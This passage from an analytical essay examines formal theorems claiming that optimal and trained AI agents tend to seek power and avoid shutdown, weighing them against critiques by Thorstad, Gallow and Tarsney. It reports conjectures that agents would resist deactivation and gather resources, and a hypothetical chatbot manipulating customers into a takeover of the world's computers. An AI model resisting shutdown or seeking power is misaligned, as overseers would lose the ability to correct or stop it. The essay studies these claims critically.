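POWER is also an idealized measure, because it assumes the agent follows the best policy whether or not the agent could find it. In the appendix's lottery example, some policy has the reader choosing the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. Turner and colleagues also give a formal example, an environment with five end states, two of which the agent can reach only through single actions hidden among an astronomical number of others. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random averages 1/2 per step. If it learns how to reach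 the three easy end states, it averages 3/4, and if it also finds the hidden actions, it averages 5/6, which is its POWER as the main theorems use the term.

### Counting over relabeled rewards

The uniform distribution treats every state alike, but other distributions can favor particular states. If "off" always has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, POWER is 1 at "off" and 0 at the hub, so no theorem could show that the hub has more POWER under every distribution.

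Turner and colleagues therefore use a counting argument. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and its *orbit* is the set of all reward functions that result from relabeling the states, which reassigns the same numbers to different states. Similarly, the orbit of a distribution over reward functions is the set of all distributions that result from relabeling the states.

Suppose the rewards 3, 1 and 0 go to "off", A and B in some order, and the agent is so farsighted that only its final state matters. There are six ways to assign them.

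| Reward of "off" | Reward of A | Reward of B | Optimal choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | "Off" |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | "Off" |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Go on, then A |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Go on, then A |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Go on, then B |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Go on, then B |

"Off" is optimal in two of the six relabelings. The paper's definition also lets the start and the hub exchange rewards with the other states, which gives 120 relabelings if all five rewards are different. "Off" beats both A and B in 40 of them, which is the same proportion.

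In the theorems, one state has at least as much POWER as another for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many relabelings give it strictly more POWER as give it strictly less. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most" in one respect, because an even split is enough. But the condition has to hold in the orbit of every distribution, including very lopsided ones, which makes it fairly strong. The authors compare it to a vote that a state with more options can tie but never lose.

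If every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, relabeling the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the orbit has a single member. "Most" then means that the comparison holds for that distribution, so the same definition covers both the POWER values of 1/2 and 2/3 and the count of two out of six. The count weights every relabeling equally, although an engineer may be far more likely to choose some reward functions than others.

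### More options, more POWER

The theorems also need a way to define when one state offers more options than another, even when the options lead to different places. The paper's main example has two rooms. In the left room, the agent can stay in the lower of two positions or move back and forth between them, but it cannot stay in the upper one. In the right room, it can do all of this and also stay in the upper position.

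Swapping each state in the left room with its counterpart on the right turns every path through the left room into a path through the right room, so the right room's options *contain a copy* of the left room's. The swap must work in pairs and match the visit distributions exactly, including when the agent reaches each state.

Using this definition, Turner and colleagues prove two results that hold at every discount rate:

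- **More options give more POWER.** If the options at one state contain a copy of the undominated options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions.
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, that action is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions. The agent must have no third action that leads to the same states.

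If the larger set also includes an option that the copy lacks, and some reward function would make that option uniquely best, then a strict majority favors the larger set in at least some orbits.

So going right tends to be better than going left, whatever the discount rate. Going either way also tends to be better than an immediate and permanent shutdown. These pairwise results don't imply that most distributions rank right above left and left above shutdown, because the distributions under which shutdown has less POWER than the left room may not be the ones under which the left room has less POWER than the right.

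On AXRP, Turner called the exact match "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". He suspected that a tiny change to the environment, such as a shift of 0.0001 in one transition, would weaken the conclusion only slightly, but he had not proved this.

The five-state example fails the requirement. An agent that goes to "off" arrives after one step, while an agent going to A first spends a step at the hub, and no exchange of labels removes that step. This matters at moderate discount rates. Let γ be 1/2 and assign the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0 to the five states in all 120 ways. "Off" is then optimal in 70 of them, a majority. When "off" has one of the four high rewards, continuing through the hub can gain very little, and a low reward at the hub outweighs that gain for an agent that cares this much about the next step.

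An average over a convenient distribution, such as uniform rewards, can favor going on even though some orbits favor "off". Going on beats "off" when the reward of "off" is less than (1 − γ) times the hub's reward plus γ times the larger of A's and B's rewards. Because the reward of "off" is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this equals the average value of that sum, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. The probability that going on is optimal is therefore 1/2 for an agent that ignores the future (γ = 0) and rises toward 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

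### Shutdown and the long run

When γ reaches 1, the paper's agents instead maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future. A single step at the hub has no effect on that average, which depends only on the state where the agent stays forever or the cycle of states it repeats forever.

This makes the condition much easier to satisfy. Together, end states A and B contain a copy of the end state "off", because "off" can trade labels with A. More generally, suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining outcomes that matter. Turner and colleagues prove that, in this case, policies that maximize average reward tend to end up in the larger set.

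The core of the proof is a swap of two rewards. If a reward function makes "off" the strictly best place to end up, swapping the rewards of "off" and A gives A the highest reward, so going on becomes strictly best. Swapping again restores the original function, so two different functions can never turn into the same one. Each relabeling that favors "off" can therefore be matched with a different one that favors going on, so at least as many relabelings favor going on as favor "off".

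In the table, the row with rewards 3, 1, 0 is paired with 1, 3, 0, and the row with 3, 0, 1 is paired with 0, 3, 1. The two remaining rows, in which B has the 3, turn a possible tie into a majority of four to two. The proofs about POWER apply the same kind of exchange to distributions over reward functions, but showing that it reverses the comparison takes more work.

The surplus grows with the number of end states beyond the hub. If the hub leads to *n* end states and all rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the *n* + 1 possible endings is equally likely to be the best. The probability that going on is optimal for a farsighted agent is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% for nine end states and 99% for ninety-nine. The 2021 theorem does not guarantee majorities this large in every orbit. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" leaves open whether an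 environment with a million suitable exchanges must have stronger incentives than an environment with one. By the time of the interview, Turner had a further result that gave numerical bounds.

The conclusion about shutdown follows as a corollary. If an agent can reach more than one state in which it could stay forever, policies that maximize average reward tend not to end up in any particular one of them. With exactly two such states, the two may be tied, but with three or more, the agent can be more likely to end up elsewhere than in the given state. For most states this is a weak result. A robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room tends not to idle in that particular spot, but it may well cross it. Shutdown is different because the agent cannot leave it, so if the agent tends not to end up there, it must tend not to enter at all.

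The paper illustrates this with Pac-Man. The example keeps the game's rules but discards its score, so a reward function can assign any number to any state. If the player moves left, a ghost kills it, while moving elsewhere leaves thousands of long-run outcomes possible. Most reward functions make it optimal not to move left, even though most of them have nothing to do with eating dots.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, found a weakness in this example. The argument depends on counting different "game over" screens as different end states, which is reasonable if each screen shows the final board or score. But if every game ends in the same blank screen, staying alive does not lead to more of these end states. Turner agreed that agents maximizing average reward would then not necessarily prefer to stay alive, and that they would be a poor model of how anyone expects a smart agent to behave. He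 suggested looking instead at agents with high discount rates that still care a little about what happens along the way.

This concession is significant because the tendency to avoid shutdown depends on how the modeler defines the states. Merging many endings into one, or splitting one into many, can change what "most" reward functions favor even if the game stays the same.

There is also a gap between results for average reward and results for a discount rate γ close to 1. POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks POWER in the limit also does so when γ is close enough to 1. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" leaves the corresponding step for optimal actions to future work. In the five-state example with uniform rewards, going on is optimal with probability 0.665 at γ = 0.99, compared with 2/3 in the limit. This suggests that the gap may often be harmless,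 although it is only one example with one reward distribution.

### When POWER is a detour

The theorem is not a tautology, because agents that do well don't necessarily seek POWER, even though POWER is defined as the ability to do well. An appendix to the 2021 paper shows this with a counterexample, again with uniform rewards and the discount rate at its limit. One action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3. The action that leads to more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3, and the other with probability 2/3.

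On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a traveler who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place. The traveler could spend an extra step on an upgrade that makes that place reachable too. The upgrade increases the traveler's options, but nearly all possible goals involve going somewhere else, so leaving immediately is best for them. POWER averages how well each goal can be achieved, while the probability that an action is optimal counts the goals for which it is the best choice. A large gain for a few goals can raise the average without changing the count much.

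The results are therefore easiest to apply at a fork, where two actions lead to separate parts of the environment and the agent cannot return. If one branch contains a copy of the other's long-run outcomes, taking that branch tends to seek POWER and to be optimal. The authors think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. Death and permanent shutdown fit this description well. Acquiring a bit more money or computing power often does not, because the agent may be able to get it later or have no use for it.

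### What the paper proves and what it conjectures

Turner and colleagues prove a statistical tendency among optimal policies. It holds in finite Markov decision processes where the agent always knows the current state, and only if the environment has the right symmetry. The theorems are about most reward functions, so they do not predict what any particular agent will do. For example, a reward function that gives 1 for being dead and 0 for everything else makes immediate death optimal.

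The same mathematics can also support reassuring predictions. If a robot has to cross a room with a vase in it, breaking the vase permanently removes options, so the result about keeping options open suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking it right away. A preference for open options can be good or bad for people, depending on whose options are at stake, and the theorems cover only the agent's.

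In their discussion, the authors go further and write that agents maximizing average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that a farsighted agent's optimal policy will usually involve gathering resources, leaving any other agents in the environment worse off. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that they offer this step "without extended argument".

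It is a large step from seeking POWER to disempowering other people. The states in the model have no internal structure, so the model cannot represent a resource that one party holds and another lacks. It also has no second agent with its own goals, so people can appear only as part of the rules that determine which state follows which. The paper cites separate experiments in which an agent that minimized a human player's control behaved like an adversary, and an agent that increased the player's control was helpful. But the authors acknowledge that they do not formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER would disempower anyone else.

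Getting from the theorem to the conjecture requires showing that people and the agent compete for the same options, as they would if both needed the same land or computers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model assumes something like this by putting usable resources in the region where people live. Such competition is plausible in many real settings, but Turner and colleagues' theorem neither assumes nor proves it.

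The paper acknowledges other limits. Most real tasks hide part of the situation from the agent. Even superhuman systems rarely learn an optimal policy in a complicated environment, though the paper argues that its main conclusions should generalize because the field keeps trying to bring policies closer to optimal. Irregular randomness in the environment can break the symmetry that the theorems need. Designers also try to choose good reward functions, so it would be wrong to treat theirs as an arbitrary member of its orbit. The paper responds that it may still be hard to specify a member that does not reward harmful power-seeking, but it does not prove this either. Turner and others later studied whether the tendency survives when the agent is not optimal.

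### How the claims changed from 2019 to 2021

The 2019 version was worded more boldly than the 2021 version, but its results covered only deterministic environments and assumed that every state's reward was drawn independently from one continuous distribution. The 2021 version allows random transitions and replaces the assumption about rewards with the count over orbits, which applies to any distribution.

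Under the older assumption, whether instrumental convergence existed in an environment could depend on the reward distribution chosen, which was independent of the environment. In one of the 2019 paper's examples, two routes are equally likely to be optimal if rewards are uniformly distributed. If high rewards are more common than low ones, so that the chance of a reward below x is x², one route becomes slightly more likely to be optimal than the other, with a probability of about 54% for γ = 1/2.

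The early paper also linked instrumental convergence to farsightedness through a theorem. Under the paper's assumptions, instrumental convergence exists beyond a state exactly when the probability that some option is optimal varies with the discount rate γ. In the five-state example, the probability that going on is optimal is 1/2 + γ/6. The 2021 results about exact copies do not have this link to farsightedness, because they apply at every discount rate.

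The larger change was in what the authors claimed to have proved. In 2019 Turner wrote that he had proved that "optimal action is likely proportional to the power it supplies the agent". He concluded that reasonable interpretations of his theorems contradicted skeptics such as Steven Pinker, who had argued that "thinking does not imply subjugating". This overstated the paper's own results, which included an example where most optimal policies do not head for the state with the most POWER.

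*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* claims in its published abstract that certain symmetries are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power, and that these symmetries exist in many environments where someone can shut down or destroy the agent. The full paper's conclusion adds that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power.

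## Whether counting reward functions assumes the conclusion

Turner and colleagues' count depends on which situations are treated as separate states and how much weight each relabeling gets, both of which are decided before any proof. Critics charge that these decisions assume the conclusion. If a modeler represents shutdown as one state and staying on as many, and then counts every relabeling equally, staying on will necessarily be optimal under most relabelings.

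### Dreamland

In a thought experiment that tests how the states are drawn, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave, and each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options in either of the two rooms from the original paper. The theorem about keeping options open then implies that, for most reward distributions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room.

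In the five-state example, suppose "off" is replaced by Dreamland, a set of four sheep-counting states, and the agent may stay in any of them. A farsighted agent ends up in whichever of the six final states has the highest reward. If the rewards are independent draws, that state is in Dreamland with probability 4/6, up from 1/3 for "off" alone. The comparison of POWER also reverses. With uniform rewards, POWER is 4/5 in Dreamland and 2/3 at the hub, so an agent that enters Dreamland and counts sheep forever is seeking POWER in the theorem's sense. With 198 of these harmless states instead of four, the agent would end up in Dreamland 99% of the time.

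Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then developers could remove the threat by teaching their systems about Dreamland, and a threat that easy to fix can't support much of a case for catastrophe. They could instead answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are nearly the same and value them about equally, and Thorstad has a lot of sympathy for that answer. But if the number of harmless states doesn't matter to the agent, then it also shouldn't matter that shutdown is only one state, and the argument for shutdown avoidance depends on that mattering.

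The fix is harder than it sounds. Dreamland attracts an agent only if the agent's reward function distinguishes between kinds of sheep-counting. Randomly drawn reward functions do this automatically, but a reward for delivering parcels would be zero in every Dreamland state. This doesn't justify the original count, though, because the Pac-Man example gives a separate reward to each of thousands of long-run outcomes, and few objectives anyone would write down make so many distinctions.

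### What counts as a state

A forum commenter had earlier raised a version of this objection with Turner, imagining a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeler includes the blog in the state, no two histories ever lead to the same state. The environment becomes a tree that branches at the same rate everywhere, and with independent rewards every state has the same POWER. In later discussion the commenter agreed that this doesn't work when the agent can lose its influence over the environment, as when someone switches it off.

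Turner replied in *MDPs are not subjective* that modelers cannot define the states however they like. A program that plays Pac-Man receives game screens and sends moves, and those inputs and outputs fix the states and actions. Someone who claims that a single game-over screen is five googolplex different states is making a false claim about the program's inputs. Turner accepted that if the claim were true, and reward functions could tell all those states apart, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

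Another reader objected that choosing an architecture is itself a subjective decision. Turner answered that the theory is meant to predict the behavior of agents that people actually build. That seems right for Pac-Man but can give odd results elsewhere. The participants also considered a sales chatbot whose actions are strings of text. If the state is just the text so far, nothing in the outside world affects what the chatbot can write next, and most reward functions give it no reason to seek anything in particular. The commenter pointed out that a reward for customers' payments might still make it optimal to write a message that manipulates the customer into starting a process that takes over most of the world's internet-connected computers. Turner replied that this was a fact about one reward function, while instrumental convergence is about most of them. Both were right, but this makes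 it hard to judge danger from the count, because a company might well choose the reward for payments.

A better answer to Dreamland is that, in the physical world, an agent that stays free can presumably count sheep too. If it can run any of the four processes in A or in B, there are eight final states outside Dreamland and four inside, and staying free is optimal with probability 8/12. This restores the original two-thirds, but only if the agent cares about every combination separately.

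| What receives its own independent reward | Probability that Dreamland is best |
|---|---|
| Each of the four Dreamland states, A and B | 4/6 |
| Dreamland as a whole, A and B | 1/3 |
| Dreamland as a whole, and everything outside it as a whole | 1/2 |
| Each process inside Dreamland, and each process combined with A or B outside | 4/12 |

The first three rows describe the same environment and differ only in what the agent cares about. Turner's reply therefore covers half of the problem, because a program's inputs determine which situations it can distinguish but not which of those differences its goals depend on.

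### From most relabelings to one agent

Suppose everyone agrees on the states, and training makes "off" the best outcome with probability 0.9, and A and B with probability 0.05 each. A farsighted agent then switches itself off nine times out of ten. Relabeling the end states moves the 0.9 to A or to B, and in both versions going on is optimal with probability 0.95. Two of the three versions favor going on, as the theorem requires, but training produced the one that favors "off", so the theorem would still be true if every system ever built switched itself off.

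Thorstad calls facts about relabeled goals "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He thinks the count could matter only as a claim about luck. On this reading, an agent that prefers shutdown could easily have ended up with some other arrangement of the same values, so developers who train many agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. But Turner's model doesn't include training, so it doesn't show how easily that could happen.

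Thorstad illustrates the point with his own upbringing. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who prefers robbery, but he doubts that he could easily have become that person. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added, there are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four acts. A crime comes out best in 18 of them, but nobody would conclude from this that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal.

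The count could still matter if training sometimes fails. Suppose that training makes "off" the best outcome with probability 0.85 and otherwise makes each end state equally likely to be best. With three end states, "off" is then best with probability 0.85 + 0.15/3 = 0.9, and A and B with 0.05 each, which is the distribution above. If the hub led to ninety-nine end states instead of two, the probability for "off" would fall only to about 0.85, and the chance that the agent goes on would rise from 10% to just under 15%. The failure rate matters far more than the count, and the theorem does not address the failure rate.

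Thorstad made a similar complaint, which he called designer neutrality, in his 2024 working paper. He argued that a theorem that assumes nothing about designers can show at most that they should use some judgment.

### The 2021 dispute over citing the theorem

Some people in AI safety had similar worries before the paper was published. In 2021 a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, reported spending probably more than 40 hours on it. The commenter counted about nineteen non-trivial definitions and could not find a simple description of the environments the main claim covered, or a reason to care about those environments in particular. The paper seemed to deal with only one convergent goal, self-preservation. An early version had claimed a theorem about acquiring resources, but by the seventh version this had become a conjecture. The commenter advised against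 citing the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about alignment.

Turner strongly disagreed with nearly all of this, except where he thought the commenter was criticizing claims that the paper did not make. The paper's conclusion already contained a warning on this point. He agreed with the advice about citation but thought it was no longer needed, though it had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different. He had hedged the paper more carefully than most work he could recall and didn't want to hedge it further.

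A third participant agreed that the paper didn't state the class of environments plainly, but said it was easy enough to describe as, roughly, those where one action leads to more long-run possibilities than another. Turner also conceded that the paper should explain its conditions better.

The commenter's hardest technical question was about randomness. If a ghost in Pac-Man moves at random and the final screen shows its position, a player who stays alive can't guarantee a particular final screen, but a player who dies now can. The theorem doesn't apply because no option that involves staying alive exactly matches that certainty.

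Suppose that in the five-state example each move from the hub goes to the wrong place one time in ten, so an agent that heads for A ends up in B with probability 0.1. "Off", A and B take the rewards 1, 0.95 and 0 in every order. If "off" has 0.95, going on is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the agent switches off. "Off" now wins four of the six relabelings instead of two, and the guarantee for every orbit fails. But with uniform random rewards, the probability that going on is optimal falls only from about 67% to 63%. A little randomness can therefore break the theorem's guarantee without changing the typical case much, which gives some support to Turner's hunch about small changes.

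Turner was right that the paper contained the warnings, but Hadshar's 2023 review still listed the theorem among "formal proofs", so the commenter's advice about citation was still needed.

### Random desires without a Markov decision process

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, approached the question using ordinary decision theory. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose basic desires are selected at random, and asked which choices instrumental rationality would favor. He found that she would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping her present desires, and toward choices that give her more options later.

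Gallow's three biases make some choices more likely but don't determine the decision, and they can conflict. For example, a safe option might leave little to chance but also leave few choices for later. In a forum discussion of his draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given case. Survival is not one of the three, and according to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, Gallow concluded that we should not give better than even odds that Sia will make choices that promote her own survival. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias toward keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

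One reader objected that comparing individual plans is the wrong test. Suppose an agent has four possible plans, and three of them begin with improving its technology. If desires are random, an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, yet three quarters of such agents will begin by improving their technology. The objection seems right, but it brings back the problem of counting, because someone has to decide that there are three such plans rather than one.

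Gallow defended his method as the most natural way of spreading probability over desires, and a charitable one given the orthogonality thesis. He asked critics who thought it was wrong which distribution they would use instead. It is fair to ask this of anyone who says that most goals favor power. The question also applies to Turner and colleagues, whose theorem covers every relabeling of a distribution without identifying the one that describes real systems.

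Gallow also doubted that a preference for open options would lead an agent to disempower people. As Thorstad summarizes the argument, disempowering humanity could close off options, such as by leaving fewer agents to interact with, and an agent can prefer to keep an option open without trying to make it as certain as possible that it will stay open. The point about fewer agents is a better argument against expecting extinction than against expecting control, since an agent that controlled people could still interact with them. The point about certainty is stronger. An agent that wants to be able to use a power station next year has some reason to protect it, but not necessarily enough to take over the country that owns it.

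### Tarsney's version

The philosopher Christian Tarsney agrees with the skeptics that nobody had formalized instrumental convergence in a satisfactory, general way, but he thinks the idea contains some truth. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he tries to express that truth without using rewards that accumulate state by state. The agent in his model moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and its utility function rates only the outcomes. That function is drawn at random from a distribution that need only treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utility functions in advance, and give no probability to valuing all outcomes equally.

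Tarsney defines power as the range of *lotteries* that an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes. If one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another branch offers, and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first branch. If the first branch also leaves room to shift the probabilities in every direction from any lottery in the second, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Extra money or computing power might come close to meeting this second condition if it raised the chance of success for whatever goal the agent had. An agent would even accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach such a position.

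Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so neither comparison often applies to them. Tarsney can compare more cases by allowing relabeled copies, as Turner does, but the results are weaker. If one branch contains a relabeled copy of another branch's lotteries, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first branch as the second, but not always more likely.

He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes, and one branch lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving a 50% chance of each of the others. A second branch lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and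 only 0.8 from the second branch. An agent that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, gets 0.5 from the first branch and 0.6 from the second. Which branch gives more power depends on what kinds of goals are common, and we can't determine that if we know nothing about agents' goals.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome is ideally placed to achieve any goal, so such power would tempt most utility maximizers unless they already expected to do very well without it or the downsides of seeking it were very large. In a world more like the present one, where many parties hold power and seeking it is risky, he expects the thesis to have relatively little predictive value. In his sense of power, one agent can have it without taking it from others. If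 a group of friends ordering pizza will all defer to anyone who suggests a topping, each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

### How much of the charge succeeds

A version of Tarsney's simplest comparison still holds with Dreamland. If the five-state example has an added door from the hub to "off", an agent that goes on can still switch off later, so a farsighted agent loses nothing by going on. If it breaks ties with a coin toss, it goes on half the time when "off" is best and always when A or B is best, or 5/6 of the time overall. If the four-state Dreamland replaces "off" and is also reachable from both places, the figure is 4/6. Adding more harmless states brings it closer to one half but never below, because the comparison depends on the agent keeping every option it had, not on how many options there are.

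Tarsney applies the same reasoning to survival. A destroyed agent has one lottery left, and with a little idealization a surviving agent could get the same one by doing nothing. This favors survival more than Gallow's conclusion does, with the important exception that an agent that ignores an order to stop cannot later bring about the outcome in which it obeyed at once. If it values that outcome, it loses something by continuing. In the modified example, the agent that prefers "off" still ends up there, by a longer route.

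Two further points support the defenders. First, the physical world limits how states can be defined, and a working system can usually do more in it than one that is switched off. Second, nobody has shown that the goals of real systems favor shutdown. In the training example, developers made "off" the best outcome, but developers mostly want their systems to do useful work, which a system that is off cannot do. Clark uses this point to build a defense that needs no distribution over goals. If a particular goal takes a month of operation to achieve, being shut down after a week makes success less likely, regardless of how shutdown affects most other goals.

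The objection about counting does not apply to this argument, but the argument has its own conditions. Clark assumes an agent that treats its goal as settled and does not take a human override as evidence that it has made a mistake. He also grants that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict behavior. The system may give more weight to obeying than to finishing its task, or it may lose more by resisting than it would gain.

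The theorem itself therefore doesn't assume its conclusion, since it takes an environment as given and proves a result about all the orbits in it. The charge does apply to anyone who uses the theorem to predict that a trained system will probably resist shutdown, because that prediction also assumes that training produces goals roughly as an even draw from the relabelings would. Neither Turner's proof nor Tarsney's establishes this assumption. Rejecting the prediction doesn't show that shutdown will be easy. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about, and a much smaller chance would probably be enough too.

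## Extensions from optimal to trained agents, and whether they describe real training

A *trained system* is a neural network whose behavior comes from adjustments based on data or reward, and it need not maximize that reward. The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power therefore doesn't apply to it directly. Two later papers tried to bring this result closer to trained systems. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) then asked what an agent would do if its goal came from training.

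### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli treat an agent as a procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function, a reward function or a number. The parameter's value determines how likely the procedure is to choose each possible outcome. A procedure is *retargetable* if changing its parameter can redirect it toward different outcomes.

The exact definition compares two sets of outcomes, such as "off" on one side and A and B on the other. The procedure is *n* times retargetable from the first set to the second if there are *n* relabelings that meet three conditions:

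- Whenever a parameter value makes the first set more likely than the second, each relabeling of that value makes the second set more likely.
- The procedure accepts all the relabeled values.
- Different relabelings never produce the same value, even if they start from different ones.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least *n* times as many values in every orbit then favor the second set as favor the first. The proof extends the 2021 paper's swapping argument by matching each value that favors "off" with *n* values that favor going on, rather than with just one. In the example, *n* is 2, because "off" can trade utilities with A or with B. If one branch contains 500 separate copies of another's options, the ratio is at least 500 to 1, which the 2021 paper did not guarantee.

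A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of that option's utility. Researchers use this rule to model agents that usually choose well but sometimes don't. If the options are "off", A and B, and their utilities are 3, 1 and 0 in some order, the exponentials of those utilities are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, for a total of 23.8. The agent therefore picks "off" with probability 0.84 if "off" has utility 3, 0.11 if it has utility 1 and 0.04 if it has utility 0. Each case covers two of the six ways to assign the utilities, so the agent is more likely to go on, by picking A or B, in four of the six.

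The theorem covers this rule and several others, including any rule that looks only at the expected utilities of the options.

| Rule | Chance of "off" when it carries 3 | When it carries 1 | When it carries 0 | Relabelings that favor going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best option | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| Pick the worst option | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 6 |
| Boltzmann rationality | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 4 of 6 |
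| Draw two options at random and keep the better one | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 4 of 6 |
| Satisficing: pick at random among options worth at least 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 of 6, with 4 ties |
| Quantilizing: pick at random from the top two-thirds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 of 6, with 4 ties |
| Pick any option at random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6 of 6 |

The three probabilities in each row add up to 1, so at most one of them can be more than a half. "Off" is the favorite only when it has the value with that probability, which happens in at most two of the six relabelings.

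The table also shows that the result has little to do with wanting power. An agent that tries to do as badly as possible passes the test, and so does one that chooses at random. Turner and Tadepalli include a rule that has no goal at all. Its parameter is a number from 1 to 6, and it chooses death only when the number is 1, so it survives under five of its six settings. An agent that chooses "off" whatever the parameter fails the test.

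The result also depends on what the random agent randomizes over. In the last row, the agent picks one of the three endings at random and then goes there. If it instead chooses between the available moves with equal probability at each fork, it switches off half the time, because it has only two moves at the start, one of which is switching off. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

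Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge to show that a prediction can reverse depending on whether an agent is retargetable over its actions or over final outcomes. At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that every action except going down the ladder is fatal. An agent that maximizes a reward attached to its first action will tend to die, because any of the five actions could carry the highest reward and four of them are fatal. An agent that maximizes a reward attached to what happens later will tend to live. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over final outcomes more worrying, but also more useful to developers.

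### From decision rules to training

For a system that learns, retargetability is a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. Turner and Tadepalli's examples come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it according to the rewards that follow. DQN, an algorithm published in 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards can train it to leave. Suppose a better algorithm explores three more rooms but learns to stay in the first because the key there earns more than a sword farther on. Swapping the rewards for the key and the sword would train it to leave.

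Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. This is plausible, because a training method is more useful if developers can use it for many tasks. But developers don't choose reward functions at random, and Thorstad expects his objections to the 2021 theorem to also apply to its extensions.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that a very capable system may pursue goals represented inside it, and that different reward functions would train different goals into it, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. They label this as speculation, but if it is correct, their theory predicts that advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking policies under most reward functions.

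### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar, of the AI company DeepMind, replaced part of that speculation with a model. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all reward functions for which the agent's behavior in the states it visited during training is optimal.

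One example is a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that runs there could be pursuing either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar next assume that training selects a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They then consider the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else, and from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training. Rearranging the rewards of states it never visited doesn't change the rewards it received in training, so they treat every such rearrangement as compatible too. (This requires that the agent could not have reached the unseen states during training by acting differently; otherwise, a large enough reward there would have made its training behavior a mistake.) Turner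 and Tadepalli's theorem then applies to the rearrangements.

The result depends on how many states the agent can reach and keep revisiting. Such a state counts if its discounted number of visits is greater than 1, the value given to the single visit to the shutdown state. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown.

The five-state example fits this model if the start is new to the agent and the hub has no reward. The discounted number of visits to A or B is γ/(1 − γ), so both states count when γ is above 1/2, and at least two-thirds of the goals then favor going on. The actual share can be much higher. At γ = 0.9, staying at A forever is worth nine times as much per unit of reward as shutting down. With rewards of 3, 1 and 0, going on is best in all six relabelings. If the rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, shutting down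 is best only when the reward for "off" is more than nine times the larger of the other two. The probability of this is 1/243, or about 0.4%.

In Turner and colleagues' model, the same agent would switch off 40% of the time. The results differ only because Krakovna and Kramar give the reward for shutdown once, while Turner and colleagues give it at every later step. It isn't obvious which is better, since an agent with a goal about the outside world might also value what happens after it is off.

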